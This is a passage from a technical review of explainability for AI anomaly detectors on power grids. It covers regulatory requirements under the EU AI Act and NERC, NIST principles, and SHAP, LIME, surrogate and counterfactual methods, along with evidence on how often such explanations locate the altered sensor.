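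Article 12 of the EU AI Act also requires automatic logging, which for a detector would mean keeping a record of its operation that investigators could consult after an incident. A company that builds a detector for its own use may have to meet the duties of both provider and deployer, and Eurelectric asked the Commission to confirm this.

Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects them. The right applies to systems listed in Annex III, "with the exception of systems listed under point 2", which covers critical infrastructure. A household that loses power because an operator believed a false alarm therefore can't use Article 86 to ask why. Even without this exception, the article wouldn't help the operator, because it protects only the people a decision affects.

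### North American standards and NERC's advice

NERC's mandatory reliability standards do not appear to require explanations for alerts. PRC-028-1 covers only disturbance recording. TOP-010-1(i) comes a little closer by requiring transmission operators to have a procedure for addressing the quality of the analysis in their real-time assessments, and to notify control-room staff if the software that processes alarms fails. A company could comply with both standards while running a detector that nobody can interpret.

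NERC's advice on AI is in a non-binding white paper on real-time operations. It recommends that tools show confidence intervals, which are ranges that show how uncertain an estimate is. For example, an alert might estimate that a fault is 12 kilometres from a substation, with a likely range of 9 to 15 (invented numbers), so a repair crew would know how much of the line to search. A detector that only flags windows of data makes no such estimate, but it could report how often past alerts with similar scores were true.

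The white paper also recommends a warning when conditions fall outside the range of the training data. This is difficult with an autoencoder, which may raise an alert only because a new solar farm has changed the flows in an area. A developer could check whether the total load, the lines in service and the solar output are within the training range, separately from the anomaly score. A high score under familiar conditions would then be stronger evidence of a fault than the same score under unfamiliar ones.

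Two other recommendations concern what happens after an alert. The first is operator feedback, in which staff record whether each alert was true so that the company can measure precision on its own grid and use the labelled events for retraining. The second is version control, which keeps a record of each model the company has used. Without it, an engineer investigating an old alert might rerun the data through a newer model, get a different score, and wrongly conclude that the operator misread the screen.

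### NIST's four principles

The American standards agency NIST has published a general account of what a good explanation needs. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, accept that not every AI system needs to explain itself. For those that do, they set out four principles:

- **Explanation:** the system supplies evidence or reasons for its output or its process.
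- **Meaningful:** the intended audience can understand the explanation.
- **Explanation accuracy:** the explanation correctly reflects how the system produced its output.
- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

Under the explanation principle, Phillips and colleagues do not require the evidence to be correct or even intelligible, so a table of 10,000 network weights would arguably qualify. The table would not meet the meaningful principle for an operator, though a developer might find it useful. The operator may also want more detail after gaining experience with the detector.

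Explanation accuracy, which is close to what other researchers call faithfulness, is different from the accuracy of the system's decisions. A detector might correctly flag a fault because of a change in frequency while its explanation attributes the alert to voltage, so the engineer starts by checking the wrong signal. It might also raise a false alarm over routine capacitor switching but correctly show that the switching caused it, which lets the operator dismiss the alert quickly. The usual scores for detectors, such as recall and precision, don't measure whether explanations are accurate. Phillips and colleagues note that researchers have established measures of decision accuracy but are still developing measures of explanation accuracy.

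The principles can also conflict. A full account of a neural network's calculation may be accurate but useless to an operator with ten minutes to respond, while a one-line reason omits most of the calculation. Phillips and colleagues allow the level of detail to vary by audience, so a company could give the operator a short reason and keep a longer account for the engineer who investigates later.

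### Guidance for operational technology

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) gives more specific advice. Operational technology means the systems that monitor and control physical equipment, including SCADA. The American and Australian governments' cybersecurity agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, published this voluntary guidance with seven other agencies from six countries on 3 December 2025.

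The agencies want operators to first consider whether an established tool without AI would meet their needs. If operators choose AI, the agencies advise them to request clear documentation of how the system reaches its decisions. They list lack of explainability as a separate risk because it makes errors harder to diagnose and can lengthen recovery after a failure.

The agencies also want companies to know how a system's false positives compare with the base rate of true positives. That comparison would expose the illustrative detector's weakness. In a hypothetical example about generator maintenance, they require false alarms to be rare and to come with enough context for staff to act on them.

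The guidance also recommends checks beyond explanations. Staff should learn to validate a system's output against other sensors or readings, such as voltage, so that they don't have to accept its explanations unchecked. Companies should log inputs, outputs and timestamps, and record the AI's actions under a separate identity from those of people and other machines. They should also set performance thresholds below which they go back to a system without AI.

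CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend exploring interpretable models and explanation tools where possible. The tools are meant to help AI developers understand their models, and the agencies call it an open question whether such tools would be adequate for operational technology. The agencies are firmer about large language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". A company that used one to write its alerts would have to make sure that the alerts didn't contain made-up causes.

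A contract can make voluntary guidance binding. The agencies advise companies to negotiate agreements that require suppliers to give explicit details of their AI features. A grid company could go further and require a detector to pass specific tests before paying for it. The texts do not prescribe such tests, but each suggests at least one.

| Text | Status | Possible test of an alert |
|---|---|---|
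| AI Act, Article 13 | Binding for high-risk detectors from 2 December 2027 | Using only the alert and the instructions, an operator can say what the alert means and how often such alerts are false |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Binding for high-risk detectors from 2 December 2027 | In a drill that mixes true and false alerts, operators reject most of the false ones and can stop the detector |
| NERC white paper | Voluntary | The alert shows its uncertainty, the model version and any unfamiliar grid conditions, and the operator can record whether it was true |
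| Phillips and colleagues, meaningful | Voluntary | Operators can restate the reason correctly in their own words |
| Phillips and colleagues, explanation accuracy | Voluntary | Replacing the readings blamed for the alert with normal ones lowers the score more than replacing other readings |
| Phillips and colleagues, knowledge limits | Voluntary | Given data from a grid layout absent from its training, the detector withholds its verdict or marks it as unreliable |
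| CISA and ASD's ACSC | Voluntary | An operator can check the alert against a separate sensor, and an auditor can later retrieve its inputs, output and time |

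## How explanations are computed after the fact

The grid company or its supplier chooses the explanation method. In most post-hoc methods, a program changes some of the readings behind an alert, runs the detector again, and records how much the score changes. The program needs those readings, a copy of the detector that it can run many times, and usually a baseline, which is a set of reference data representing "normal". The engineer typically sees a bar chart with one bar per input.

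### Sharing out a score

A simple way to explain a detector's score is to replace one reading at a time with a normal one and measure how far the score falls. For example, a hypothetical detector scores an event at 0.90 from two inputs, voltage and current. The score falls to 0.30 with a normal current, to 0.40 with a normal voltage, and to 0.10 with both. Current therefore seems to account for 0.60 of the score and voltage for 0.50. These add up to 1.10, but replacing both readings lowers the score by only 0.80. The total is too high because the detector reacts partly to the combination of an unusual voltage and an unusual current, and this method counts that part twice.

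Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid double counting. The program starts from normal readings, replaces them with the real ones one at a time, and credits each with the change it makes to the model's output. The credit depends on the order, so the program averages it over every order.

| Order in which the real readings return | Voltage's credit | Current's credit |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage, then current | 0.20 | 0.60 |
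| Current, then voltage | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.45 |

The two averages add up to 0.80, the whole rise. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the SHAP family of methods on this calculation. For n inputs, the share of input i is

φ_i = Σ_S |S|!(n−|S|−1)!/n! · [v(S∪{i}) − v(S)]

Here S runs over the sets of inputs that exclude i, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the score when the detector has real readings only for the inputs in S. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which the inputs in S, and no others, come before i. With two inputs, the fraction is always 1/2, so voltage's share is ½(0.30 − 0.10) + ½(0.90 − 0.40) = 0.35.

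On the engineer's chart, the bars start at the base value of 0.10 and climb to 0.90. A reading that made the event look more normal would have a negative bar.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain a score as a sum of shares, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the shares add up to the score, a missing input gets no share, and an input's share never falls when the model changes to rely on it more. The third property, consistency, matters when comparing two versions of a detector. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, showed that several popular importance measures for decision trees lack it. With those measures, the importance assigned to electric current could drop after an update that made the detector depend on it more.

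Lundberg and colleagues also found that many people divide credit as SHAP does. They showed 34 online participants a small decision tree in which a fever and a cough together raised a patient's risk from 20 to 80, and asked them to divide the 60 points between the symptoms. The most common answer was an equal split, which SHAP also gives.

A single bar per input doesn't show how much of the score came from inputs acting together. Lundberg and colleagues therefore propose interaction values, which separate that part. In the illustrative case, voltage alone adds 0.20 and current alone adds 0.30, so the remaining 0.30 comes from the two together. That last number can be the most useful of the three to an engineer, because low voltage with high current suggests a short circuit, while either alone has many harmless causes.

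A detector can't run with gaps in its input, so the program must fill in the readings that S leaves out. In theory, v(S) is the expected score given the available readings, so the filled-in values should be plausible alongside them. In practice, many programs draw the values from the baseline as if the inputs were independent. But circuit laws link voltage and current, so the program may score combinations that could never occur on a real grid. The choice of baseline also affects the shares, sometimes enough to change which input ranks first.

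When a detector uses network data as well as electrical measurements, the shares can help staff decide whom to call. According to *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026), a high score that comes mainly from message timing and protocol inputs suggests a cyber event, while large shares for both kinds of input suggest a combined cyber and physical event. This is a sensible starting point, but a careful false data injection attack could leave the network traffic looking normal, so that the score is attributed entirely to the electrical measurements.

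### The cost of trying every combination

Two inputs have four possible sets, and each further input doubles the number. The six signals of one PMU have 64 sets, and the 24 signals of four PMUs have nearly 17 million. If every reading in one of Hu and Cheng's five-second windows counts as a separate input, there are 900 inputs, and the number of sets has 271 digits. For each set, the program may also have to run the detector many times to average over the baseline.

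Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, works with any detector and tries only a sample of the sets. It proceeds in three steps:

1. It draws a sample of sets, fills in the missing readings for each, and records the detector's scores.
2. It gives each set a weight that depends on its size.
3. It fits a linear regression to the scores, with one on-off variable per input. The coefficients are estimates of the Shapley values.

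The weight of a set is (n−1) / [C(n,|S|) · |S| · (n−|S|)], where C(n,|S|) is the number of sets of that size. With six signals, a set of one or five has a weight of 1/6, and a set of three has 1/36. Nearly empty and nearly full sets get more weight than mid-sized ones because they come closer to isolating one signal's effect. The empty and full sets have infinite weight, which forces the shares to add up exactly. The individual shares are still estimates that can vary with the sample.

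Tree SHAP needs no sample, but it works only on decision trees and models that add trees together, such as random forests. When a tree splits on an available reading, the program follows the matching branch. When the reading is missing, it follows both branches and weights them by how much of the training data went each way. Repeating this for every set of available readings would take exponential time, so Lundberg and colleagues pass through each tree once, tracking the proportion of sets of each size that would reach each branch. The time then grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth. They explained one output of a model with 1,000 trees and 100 inputs in 0.08 seconds.

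*Self-Verifying Anomaly Detection using Explainable AI for Cybersecurity of DER Networks* (2026) describes a detector for the networks that connect small generators and batteries. It applies SHAP to LightGBM, a model that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, using traffic in DNP3, a common protocol for grid equipment. Each explanation took 14.5 milliseconds, which is fast enough for a control room. At that speed, explaining the 510 daily alerts of the earlier illustrative detector would take about seven seconds of computing. The system also checks whether each decision agrees with its SHAP shares. The detector's accuracy was above 98%, but average consistency was 44.6%, which is low for a check meant to confirm that an alert is sound.

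### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) is slightly older than SHAP. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) starts from the idea that even a complicated model may behave simply near a single case. LIME makes thousands of altered copies of the case and gets the model's output for each. It weights the copies by how closely they resemble the original, then fits a linear model limited to a few inputs. An engineer sees those inputs, each with a positive or negative weight.

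For example, LIME might approximate a detector near one alert as 0.2 + 0.5 × (current is abnormal) + 0.1 × (voltage is abnormal). This formula applies only near that alert, and the weights could be quite different for another. If the detector's score is strongly nonlinear even near the alert, no linear formula will fit well. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that LIME can measure how well the formula fits the altered copies and report this with the explanation.

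Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME and Kernel SHAP use the same kind of regression with different weights. LIME's developers chose its weights by judgement, so its contributions do not necessarily add up to the score. However, an engineer may find a list limited to three inputs easier to use than 24 bars. LIME's speed depends on the model. Ribeiro and colleagues needed less than three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees, but about ten minutes for one from a large image-recognition network.

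Explanations can show developers when an accurate model relies on irrelevant features. In an example from the LIME paper, a text classifier distinguished messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. A grid detector could similarly learn to recognise attacks from quirks of the laboratory setup used to simulate them.

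Paul, Vijayshankar and Macwan (2024), in *Demystifying Cyberattacks*, tried LIME on solar-plant data at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory. They took six inputs (the forecast power, measured power and control setpoint of two inverters) and falsified random values by deleting them or changing them, for example multiplying them by five. XGBoost, another model built from many trees, then sorted the rows into normal data and the two kinds of attack. It misclassified only two of 1,452 test rows, though about 94% of those rows were attacks. *Demystifying Cyberattacks* cautions that such a near-perfect result may indicate overfitting or leaked data.

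For one attack, LIME showed a long red bar for the forecast power of one inverter and green bars for three other inputs. Paul and colleagues infer that nobody had tampered with those three. But a green bar means only that the value pushed the classifier towards "normal", and a well-chosen false value would do the same. The researchers had a record of every value they had altered, so they could have counted how often the longest red bar fell on one of them. They do not report this count, so their study shows what an engineer would see but does not establish how often the explanation would be right.

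### Surrogates for the whole detector

A global surrogate is a simple model that imitates the detector across all its inputs, not just near one alert. The developer runs the detector on a large set of windows and trains a small decision tree to predict its outputs. The engineer can then read the tree, which might show that the detector usually raises an alert when frequency changes quickly while voltage is low. Because the tree is trained to match the detector's outputs, whether or not they were correct, a good surrogate reproduces the detector's mistakes.

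The developer also has to measure how often the tree and the detector agree, but this figure is easy to misread because alerts are rare. The example detector described earlier flags about 510 of 100,000 windows, so a surrogate that never raised an alert would agree with it 99.5% of the time without explaining any of its alerts. Agreement on the flagged windows alone is a much better measure.

*Interpretability, Explainability and Trust Metrics in Anomaly Detection Method* (Wang, Chen and Mahapatra, 2025) combines a global surrogate with SHAP to examine an existing ensemble, a detector that merges the results of several models. The study used PMU data and was done for the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), an American government laboratory. PNNL slides from 2022 describe an ensemble of this kind, possibly the same one. It first detects an event and then characterises the anomaly,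 merging the outputs of several classifiers according to their confidence.

Wang and colleagues' framework uses only the detector's inputs and predictions, so it would suit a grid company whose supplier keeps the model secret. They found the framework effective and concluded that the surrogate and SHAP work well together, because the surrogate describes the detector's general behaviour while SHAP explains individual predictions.

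SHAP normally runs the detector on altered readings, which a company can't do if it has only a log of past outputs. It would usually have to train a stand-in model on the log and apply SHAP to that instead. The shares would then describe the stand-in exactly, but they would describe the real detector only as far as the two models agree, which is least certain for unusual events. A supplier could remove most of this problem by letting customers submit altered readings to the detector without showing them the model.

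### Which sensor the autoencoder failed to rebuild

An autoencoder supplies a rough explanation at almost no extra cost. Its anomaly score is a sum over the inputs,

L = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i)²

where x_i is a reading and x′_i is the rebuilt value. The program only has to sort the terms. If the total is 0.020 and the current at one PMU contributes 0.016 (invented numbers), that current accounts for 80% of the score.

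The faulty sensor doesn't always have the largest error. A bad voltage reading can distort the short list of numbers from which the network rebuilds all the readings, making the rebuilt currents wrong too. *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP* (2019) therefore adds a second step. After picking the inputs with the largest errors, the program uses SHAP to find which readings most affected the rebuilt value of each. In the example, the engineer might learn that the network produced a low current value because the voltage reading was too high, and would then test the voltage sensor first.

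A shorter method applies SHAP to the total error. *Utilizing XAI technique to improve autoencoder based model* (2021) does this for attacks on computer networks. The base value was 0.025, a normal case had an error of 0.01, and an attack had an error of 0.73, so the shares for the attack added up to about 0.71. The shares also identified the 30 inputs that contributed most to the errors, and these were used to build an improved detector.

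Ranking the signals by reconstruction error would only partly explain an alert from Hu and Cheng's detector. The reconstruction error splits by signal, but the discriminator produces one score for the whole window. The developers would need SHAP or a similar method to divide that score among the six signals.

### Explaining a window of time

With 900 readings in a window, even perfect Shapley values would be hard to use, because each reading would have a tiny share. Most methods for time series therefore group the readings. If all 150 readings of a signal count as one input, a PMU has six inputs and only 64 sets, so the program can try them all. The result shows which signal mattered but not when. Cutting each signal into five one-second pieces shows both but creates 30 inputs and about a billion sets, so the program has to sample again.

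*An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) compares eight ways of dividing a time series into segments, including segments of equal length. It also divides each segment's SHAP value by the segment's length, so that long segments don't look important just because they contain more readings. *timeXplain* (Mujkanovic, Doskoč and colleagues, 2020) extends the idea from time segments to frequency bands. This should suit power oscillations, because a grid engineer would find it more useful to know that an alert came from a 0.4-hertz swing (an invented figure) than to see a list of important seconds.

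Grouping inputs also saves time. Hertel, Pütz and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers*, timed explanations of forecasts, rather than alerts, using demand data from TransnetBW, a German transmission operator. A standard SHAP program took 484 seconds to explain one week's forecast, but only 3.5 seconds when past demand was grouped by day. The researchers also trained their own model to forecast with some inputs missing. Explaining its forecast took 0.6 seconds and required no filled-in values, but the model took longer to train and had about 1% more forecast error. The 484-second explanation would be too slow for an operator with ten minutes to handle an alert, but the other two would be fast enough.

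### Falsified signals at a reactor

Dahm, Theos and colleagues (2025), in *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework*, applied SHAP over time windows to data from a small research reactor at Purdue University. In the attack they studied, an intruder replays a recording of an earlier shutdown, so the operators believe the reactor has stopped while it is still running at high power. This attack would also work on grid measurements.

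The researchers collected 265,000 seconds of real operating data and trained a neural network on normal operation only. The network uses eight signals from the last 30 seconds to forecast the neutron count, a measure of the reactor's power, five seconds ahead. The detector averages the residuals over the last five seconds and the last 60, and flags the current second if either average is too high. In tests with inserted recordings, it caught about 81% of the falsified seconds and raised no false alarms. On ordinary data, it wrongly flagged 0.8% of seconds, or about 700 a day in continuous operation.

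Dahm and colleagues explained flagged windows by applying SHAP to the forecast error. They changed the baseline because the reactor's average power over the year is not a normal state at any given moment. Their baseline holds the neutron count and control-rod positions at their values from the start of the window and sets all movement to zero. The SHAP values therefore show which signals' changes during the last 30 seconds affected the error.

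The falsified signals tended to have negative shares, meaning they made the error smaller, because they all came from the same recording and so agreed with the false neutron count. The shares of the genuine signals were close to zero. An engineer who looked for the largest positive bar, as with most SHAP charts, would miss the falsified signals. The researchers found the pattern by averaging over several known attacks, but an operator would have to recognise it in a single alert.

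They also wrote rules that compare pairs of signals, and these were often more direct. The table shows, for each attack, the rule that was broken most often during the flagged seconds.

| Falsified signals | Rule | Flagged seconds that broke it |
|---|---|---|
| Neutron count | The count must match its own rate of change | 100% |
| Neutron count and its rate of change | The rate must not vary widely while the rods are still | 24.5% |
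| Neutron count, its rate of change and rod positions | Rod positions must match the rods' recorded movement | 94% |

Each rule was broken in at most 1% of the flagged seconds from normal operation. A broken rule immediately shows which two signals disagree, and an engineer can check it without knowing anything about SHAP. However, writing the rules required knowledge of this particular reactor, and the rules did poorly on the second attack. SHAP required less of this knowledge and picked out the falsified rate of change in that attack as well. Dahm and colleagues tested only false shutdowns, so the pattern in the shares may not hold for a drifting sensor or a slower attack.

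### Explainers for graph neural networks

Explainers for graph neural networks usually produce a mask, a set of weights that marks some lines and readings as important. Perturbation methods such as GNNExplainer find the mask by changing parts of the graph and measuring how the output changes. Gradient methods use the network's internals to calculate how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in each input. One of them, Integrated Gradients, adds up this sensitivity along a path from a baseline to the actual readings.

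*Explainable Graph Neural Networks for Power Grid Fault Detection* (Bosso, Chang and colleagues, 2025) compared seven explainers on a graph neural network that locates short circuits. The study simulated between about 27,000 and 38,000 faults on each of three standard test grids, with 34, 123 and 390 buses, varying the fault type, demand and solar output. The network receives the voltage magnitude and angle on each phase at every bus and picks the fault's location from a list. It located faults more accurately than three simpler models on all three grids. The study does not cover false alarms, because the network was not asked to decide whether a fault had occurred.

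The researchers let each explainer select ten connections and then ran two tests. In the first, they removed the selected part of the graph and counted how often the predicted location changed. In the second, they kept only the selected part and counted how often the prediction stayed the same. They combined the two results in a harmonic mean, which is high only if both are high. For example, results of 0.9 and 0.3 would give 0.45, compared with an ordinary average of 0.6. As a control, they repeated the tests with random masks.

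Integrated Gradients did best on the two smaller grids. The other gradient methods mostly did no better than random masks even on the smallest grid, although their charts would have looked just as convincing to an engineer. GNNExplainer and the similar GraphMask usually kept enough of the graph to reproduce the prediction, but removing what they selected changed the prediction less often than with any other method. A grid with many measurements may contain several sets of readings that each reveal the fault, in which case no single set is essential.

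All the explainers tended to do worse on the larger grids. Bosso and colleagues attribute this to the grids' complexity and the greater number of possible locations. The fixed limit of ten connections may also have contributed, since ten is almost a third of the lines on the 34-bus grid but a small fraction on the others. A test that raised the limit with grid size would help separate the two causes.

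For a fault at bus 802 on the smallest grid, the engineer would see a map with the selected lines in red and a bar chart of the voltage readings. Integrated Gradients gave voltage magnitudes more weight than angles, and gave phase 3 the most weight. The engineer could check this against the relay records for phase 3 before sending a crew. The two tests measure how faithfully the explanations reflect the network's behavior, but they can't show whether that behavior makes electrical sense.

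### The smallest change that would have cleared the alert

Counterfactual explanations describe what would have had to be different. For an alert, the program looks for altered readings x′ that are as close as possible to the real readings x but keep the score at or below the threshold η:

minimise Σ_i |x′_i − x_i|, subject to score(x′) ≤ η

Counterfactual explanations chosen to minimize the sum of absolute differences from the original readings tend to change only a few readings. An engineer might see "There would have been no alert if the voltage at this bus had been 0.93 of its rated value instead of 0.88" (invented numbers). This shows how close the event was to the alert threshold, which an attribution chart does not.

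*Counterfactual Explanations for Power System Optimisation* (Fritz and Bukhsh, 2025) uses the method to explain which generators a grid operator chooses to run. In its example, a five-bus grid takes only 234 megawatts from its cheapest generator, and a user asks why it does not take at least 400. The program finds that it would have done so if demand at one bus had been 190 megawatts instead of 140. The extra demand relieves a congested line elsewhere, a surprising effect that a ranking of the inputs would not have revealed.

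An alert can have several counterfactuals. In the two-input example at the start of this section, suppose the threshold is 0.50. A normal current would bring the score down to 0.30 and a normal voltage would bring it down to 0.40, so either would clear the alert. If a program reported only one counterfactual, the engineer would think the other reading didn't matter.

The program also needs limits on what it may change. Fritz and Bukhsh let only demand vary and keep the network fixed. For an alert, the limits would have to rule out combinations of voltage and current that break the laws of electric circuits, or the explanation might describe a grid that can't exist. Fritz and Bukhsh found that using data from problems they had already solved made the search much faster. A grid company could do something similar by searching its records for the most similar window that did not raise an alert.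 The difference between the two windows would rarely be the smallest possible change, but the matching window would come from the company's own grid, and the engineer could look up what was happening at the time.

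## When computed explanations are wrong or unstable

A post-hoc explanation can be unfaithful, meaning that it misidentifies the readings the detector relied on. A faithful explanation can still lead the engineer to the wrong equipment if the detector relied on a healthy sensor that was showing the effects of a fault elsewhere. The bar chart looks equally convincing in both cases. When researchers compared explanations with the known locations of attacks on industrial equipment, the part the attacker had altered ranked first in at most 39% of the attacks that each detector caught.

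### Choosing a baseline

SHAP divides the difference between the alert's score and the baseline's average score among the inputs, so each input's share depends on the choice of baseline. Suppose a detector scores a transformer by adding 0.01 for each megawatt of load and 0.02 for each degree of oil temperature, and raises an alert at 50 megawatts and 70 degrees (invented numbers). When the score is a sum like this, each input's share is its weight times the difference between its value and its baseline average.

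| Baseline | Average load | Average oil temperature | Load's share | Temperature's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hours of the year | 30 MW | 40 °C | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Hot afternoons only | 35 MW | 65 °C | 0.15 | 0.10 |

Both rows are correct. The oil is hot compared with the rest of the year, but compared with other hot afternoons, the load is the more unusual reading. An engineer who already knows the weather learns more from the second row. An engineer who doesn't know which baseline the program used could misread either row.

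*Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (Noorchenarboo and Grolinger, 2025) compared two ways of choosing a baseline. The researchers trained ten kinds of neural network to forecast the electricity use of five buildings: a home, a factory, a clinic, a shop and an office. Each forecast used 48 hours of past consumption, weather and calendar data, and an hour counted as an anomaly if its forecast error was far outside the usual range. The researchers explained the forecasts with LIME, a permutation method and three versions of SHAP. They ran each method once with a random baseline and once with the 100 training samples most similar to the anomaly.

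In one case, the forecast for a home's consumption was 1.60 and the actual value was 4.75. Calendar inputs such as the month ranked highest when the explanation was computed with a random baseline, but past consumption and the weather ranked highest when it was computed with similar samples.

Across the 25 combinations of building and method, the similar baseline reduced the spread of the attributions by 38% on average. The reduction ranged from 4% to 80% and was statistically significant in 15 combinations. However, Noorchenarboo and Grolinger measured the spread across different anomalies, not across repeated explanations of the same one, so the reduction does not show that the explanations became more reproducible. Part of the reduction may also occur because a similar baseline makes the attributions smaller, which narrows their spread. In the transformer example, the shares add up to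 0.80 with the first baseline and only 0.25 with the second, because hot afternoons are closer to the event.

The study did not test which baseline gave more faithful explanations. Comparing a summer peak with other summer peaks still seems sensible for a grid company, since it leaves out effects that the engineer already expects. The main risk is that the similar samples include unnoticed earlier cases of the same fault, which would then count as normal.

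The forecasting set-up also limits what the shares can reveal, whichever baseline is used. The actual consumption of 4.75 was not an input to the forecast, so the shares explain only why the network expected 1.60. If consumption was high because someone had left a heater on, the chart would not show that cause.

### Measurements that move together

Voltages at neighbouring buses usually rise and fall together, which makes it hard to divide an anomaly score between them. In an invented example, the voltages at buses A and B are always equal, the detector uses only A, and an event raises the score by 0.60. If the explanation program fills in missing readings independently of the available ones, it assigns 0.60 to A and nothing to B. If it fills them in with values that fit the available readings, either voltage determines the other, so it assigns 0.30 to each, even though the detector never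 uses B.

The first result is more faithful here, but it depends on scoring impossible combinations, such as a low voltage at A with a normal one at B. A more complicated detector could give these combinations almost any score.

Retraining can also change how credit is divided among inputs. If a new version of the detector gives A and B equal weight, its scores stay the same as long as the voltages agree, but A's share falls from 0.60 to 0.30 and B's rises from 0 to 0.30. An engineer comparing this month's alerts with last month's might conclude that the trouble had spread to B. If the credit were split equally among 20 such buses, each would get 0.03, and an unrelated input with a share of 0.05 would rank first.

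One remedy is to add up the shares of closely related readings and show them as a single bar, such as "voltages in the northern area". This hides which bus contributed most, but the separate shares were not a reliable guide to that. *Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution* (2025) instead models the interactions between inputs directly. The method's computing time grows in proportion to the size of the problem, and it performs well on attacks that alter a single input.

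### Running the explanation again

Kernel SHAP and LIME rely on random samples, so two runs on the same alert can produce different charts. Noorchenarboo and Grolinger warn that this inconsistency can reduce users' trust. To measure it, a developer can explain one alert 50 times with different random seeds and count how often each input ranks first. The ranking is stable if current comes first in 48 runs, but if current comes first in 28 and voltage in 22, the chart should show a tie. Taking more samples reduces the variation, but halving it requires roughly four times as many.

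A supplier could also fix the random seed so that every run gives the same chart. That would meet a requirement for reproducible results, such as ERCOT's, but it would hide the uncertainty from the engineer. Some methods, including Tree SHAP and Integrated Gradients, use no random sampling, so they pass the test automatically. Passing doesn't make an explanation right, since a program that ranked the same sensor first for every alert would also pass.

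### Deletion tests

Deletion tests, like the one Bosso and colleagues ran on their graph neural network, measure how faithful an explanation is to the model. For an anomaly detector, the developer checks whether replacing the explanation's top-ranked readings with normal ones lowers the anomaly score more than replacing randomly chosen readings does.

In *Automated processing of eXplainable Artificial Intelligence outputs in deep learning models*, Floreale, Baraldi and colleagues (2025) used a more thorough version on photographs of power-line insulators. Their program divided each image into 256 squares, blanked out a random 20% of them, and recorded how much the classifier's output changed. It repeated this 10,000 times, then calculated the correlation between these changes and the importance the explanation had assigned to the blanked squares. A correlation near 1 means the explanation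 reliably shows which parts of the image affect the output, and one near 0 means it does not.

Blanking is harder with grid data because setting a voltage to zero imitates an outage, which could raise the anomaly score instead of lowering it. A normal voltage is a better replacement, but the developer again has to choose a baseline. If the test and the explanation share an unsuitable baseline, the test won't expose the problem.

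A good explanation can fail a test that replaces the top-ranked readings if other readings carry the same information as those replaced, so the developer should replace related readings together. Even then, the test can't show whether the engineer would find a fault at the top-ranked sensor.

### Testing against a known fault location

To find that out, researchers need events whose location they already know. In *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024) collected 156 manipulations of industrial control systems. Of these, 67 were real attacks that operators staged at SWaT and WADI, two water facilities in Singapore. The other 89 took place in a simulated chemical plant. Each manipulation altered a sensor or an actuator (a device, such as a valve or pump, that acts on the process).

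The researchers trained five detectors that produce a separate error for every sensor and actuator. They first tried the simplest explanation, ranking these components by error at the moment of detection.

| Detector | Altered part ranked first | Altered part in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Linear forecast of each signal from its own past | 8% | 35% |
| PASAD (each signal's distance from its usual pattern) | 18% | 47% |
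| Convolutional neural network | 39% | 68% |
| GRU neural network | 30% | 72% |
| LSTM neural network | 24% | 66% |

The first two detectors may have done worst because they treat each signal separately. When other equipment responds to an attack, these detectors cannot detect that the response is consistent with the altered reading. Fung and colleagues cite an earlier study with much better results, in which the largest errors located eight out of ten attacks at SWaT, but that study did not evaluate the other 22 attacks in the dataset.

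At the moment of detection, more elaborate methods were no better at identifying the altered part than the neural networks' raw errors. The researchers tested eight and continued with the best three: SHAP, LEMNA (a relative of LIME designed for security) and saliency maps, which use the network's gradients. In a list of 100 parts, the raw errors would have ranked the altered part between 14th and 19th on average, compared with between 19th and 26th for the three methods.

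Timing explains much of this. In one attack at SWaT, the attacker raised the reading of a chemical sensor, AIT504, which caused part of the plant to shut down. The error on AIT504 was too small to trigger an alert. The detector raised an alert more than 100 seconds later, after other equipment had responded and moved away from its expected values. A perfectly faithful explanation would list the other equipment, because its behavior raised the score. The same could happen on a grid if a false voltage reading led to capacitor switching and the detector then flagged the resulting change in power flows.

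Very early detection causes the opposite problem. These neural networks read 50 time steps at once, so an alert five steps into an attack is based on 90% normal data. The convolutional network detected 103 manipulations, 52 of them within the first 50 steps and 41 after 100 or more. It detected only ten in between, when explanations were usually most accurate.

When Fung and colleagues gave the explanation methods a window that began exactly when the attack did, LEMNA's average position for the convolutional network improved from about 25th in 100 to 11th. LEMNA then beat the raw errors for all three neural networks. Nobody knows the start time during a real attack, but an engineer investigating the next day might be able to work it out from the records. Explanations may therefore be more reliable for investigations than for live alerts.

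Results also varied by type of equipment. The neural networks' raw errors worked better for sensors than for actuators, while the other methods worked best for actuators with a continuous range of settings. All the methods did poorly on actuators that can only be on or off. This matters for grid companies because circuit breakers are either open or closed, and an attacker who can open them can cut off customers. Small manipulations were also harder to locate than large ones, though an engineer might notice the large ones without help.

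### When methods disagree

Since the best method depends on the equipment and the timing, a company that runs two methods will sometimes find that they rank different sensors first. If only one sensor is faulty, at least one method has ranked the wrong sensor first. Both rankings could still be faithful to the model, because a reconstruction error measures how abnormal a reading looks, while a SHAP value measures how much the reading affected the model's output.

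Agreement between explanation methods is reassuring only if the methods could fail independently. Kernel SHAP and LIME, for example, both run the detector on altered readings, so they may make the same mistake if those readings are physically impossible.

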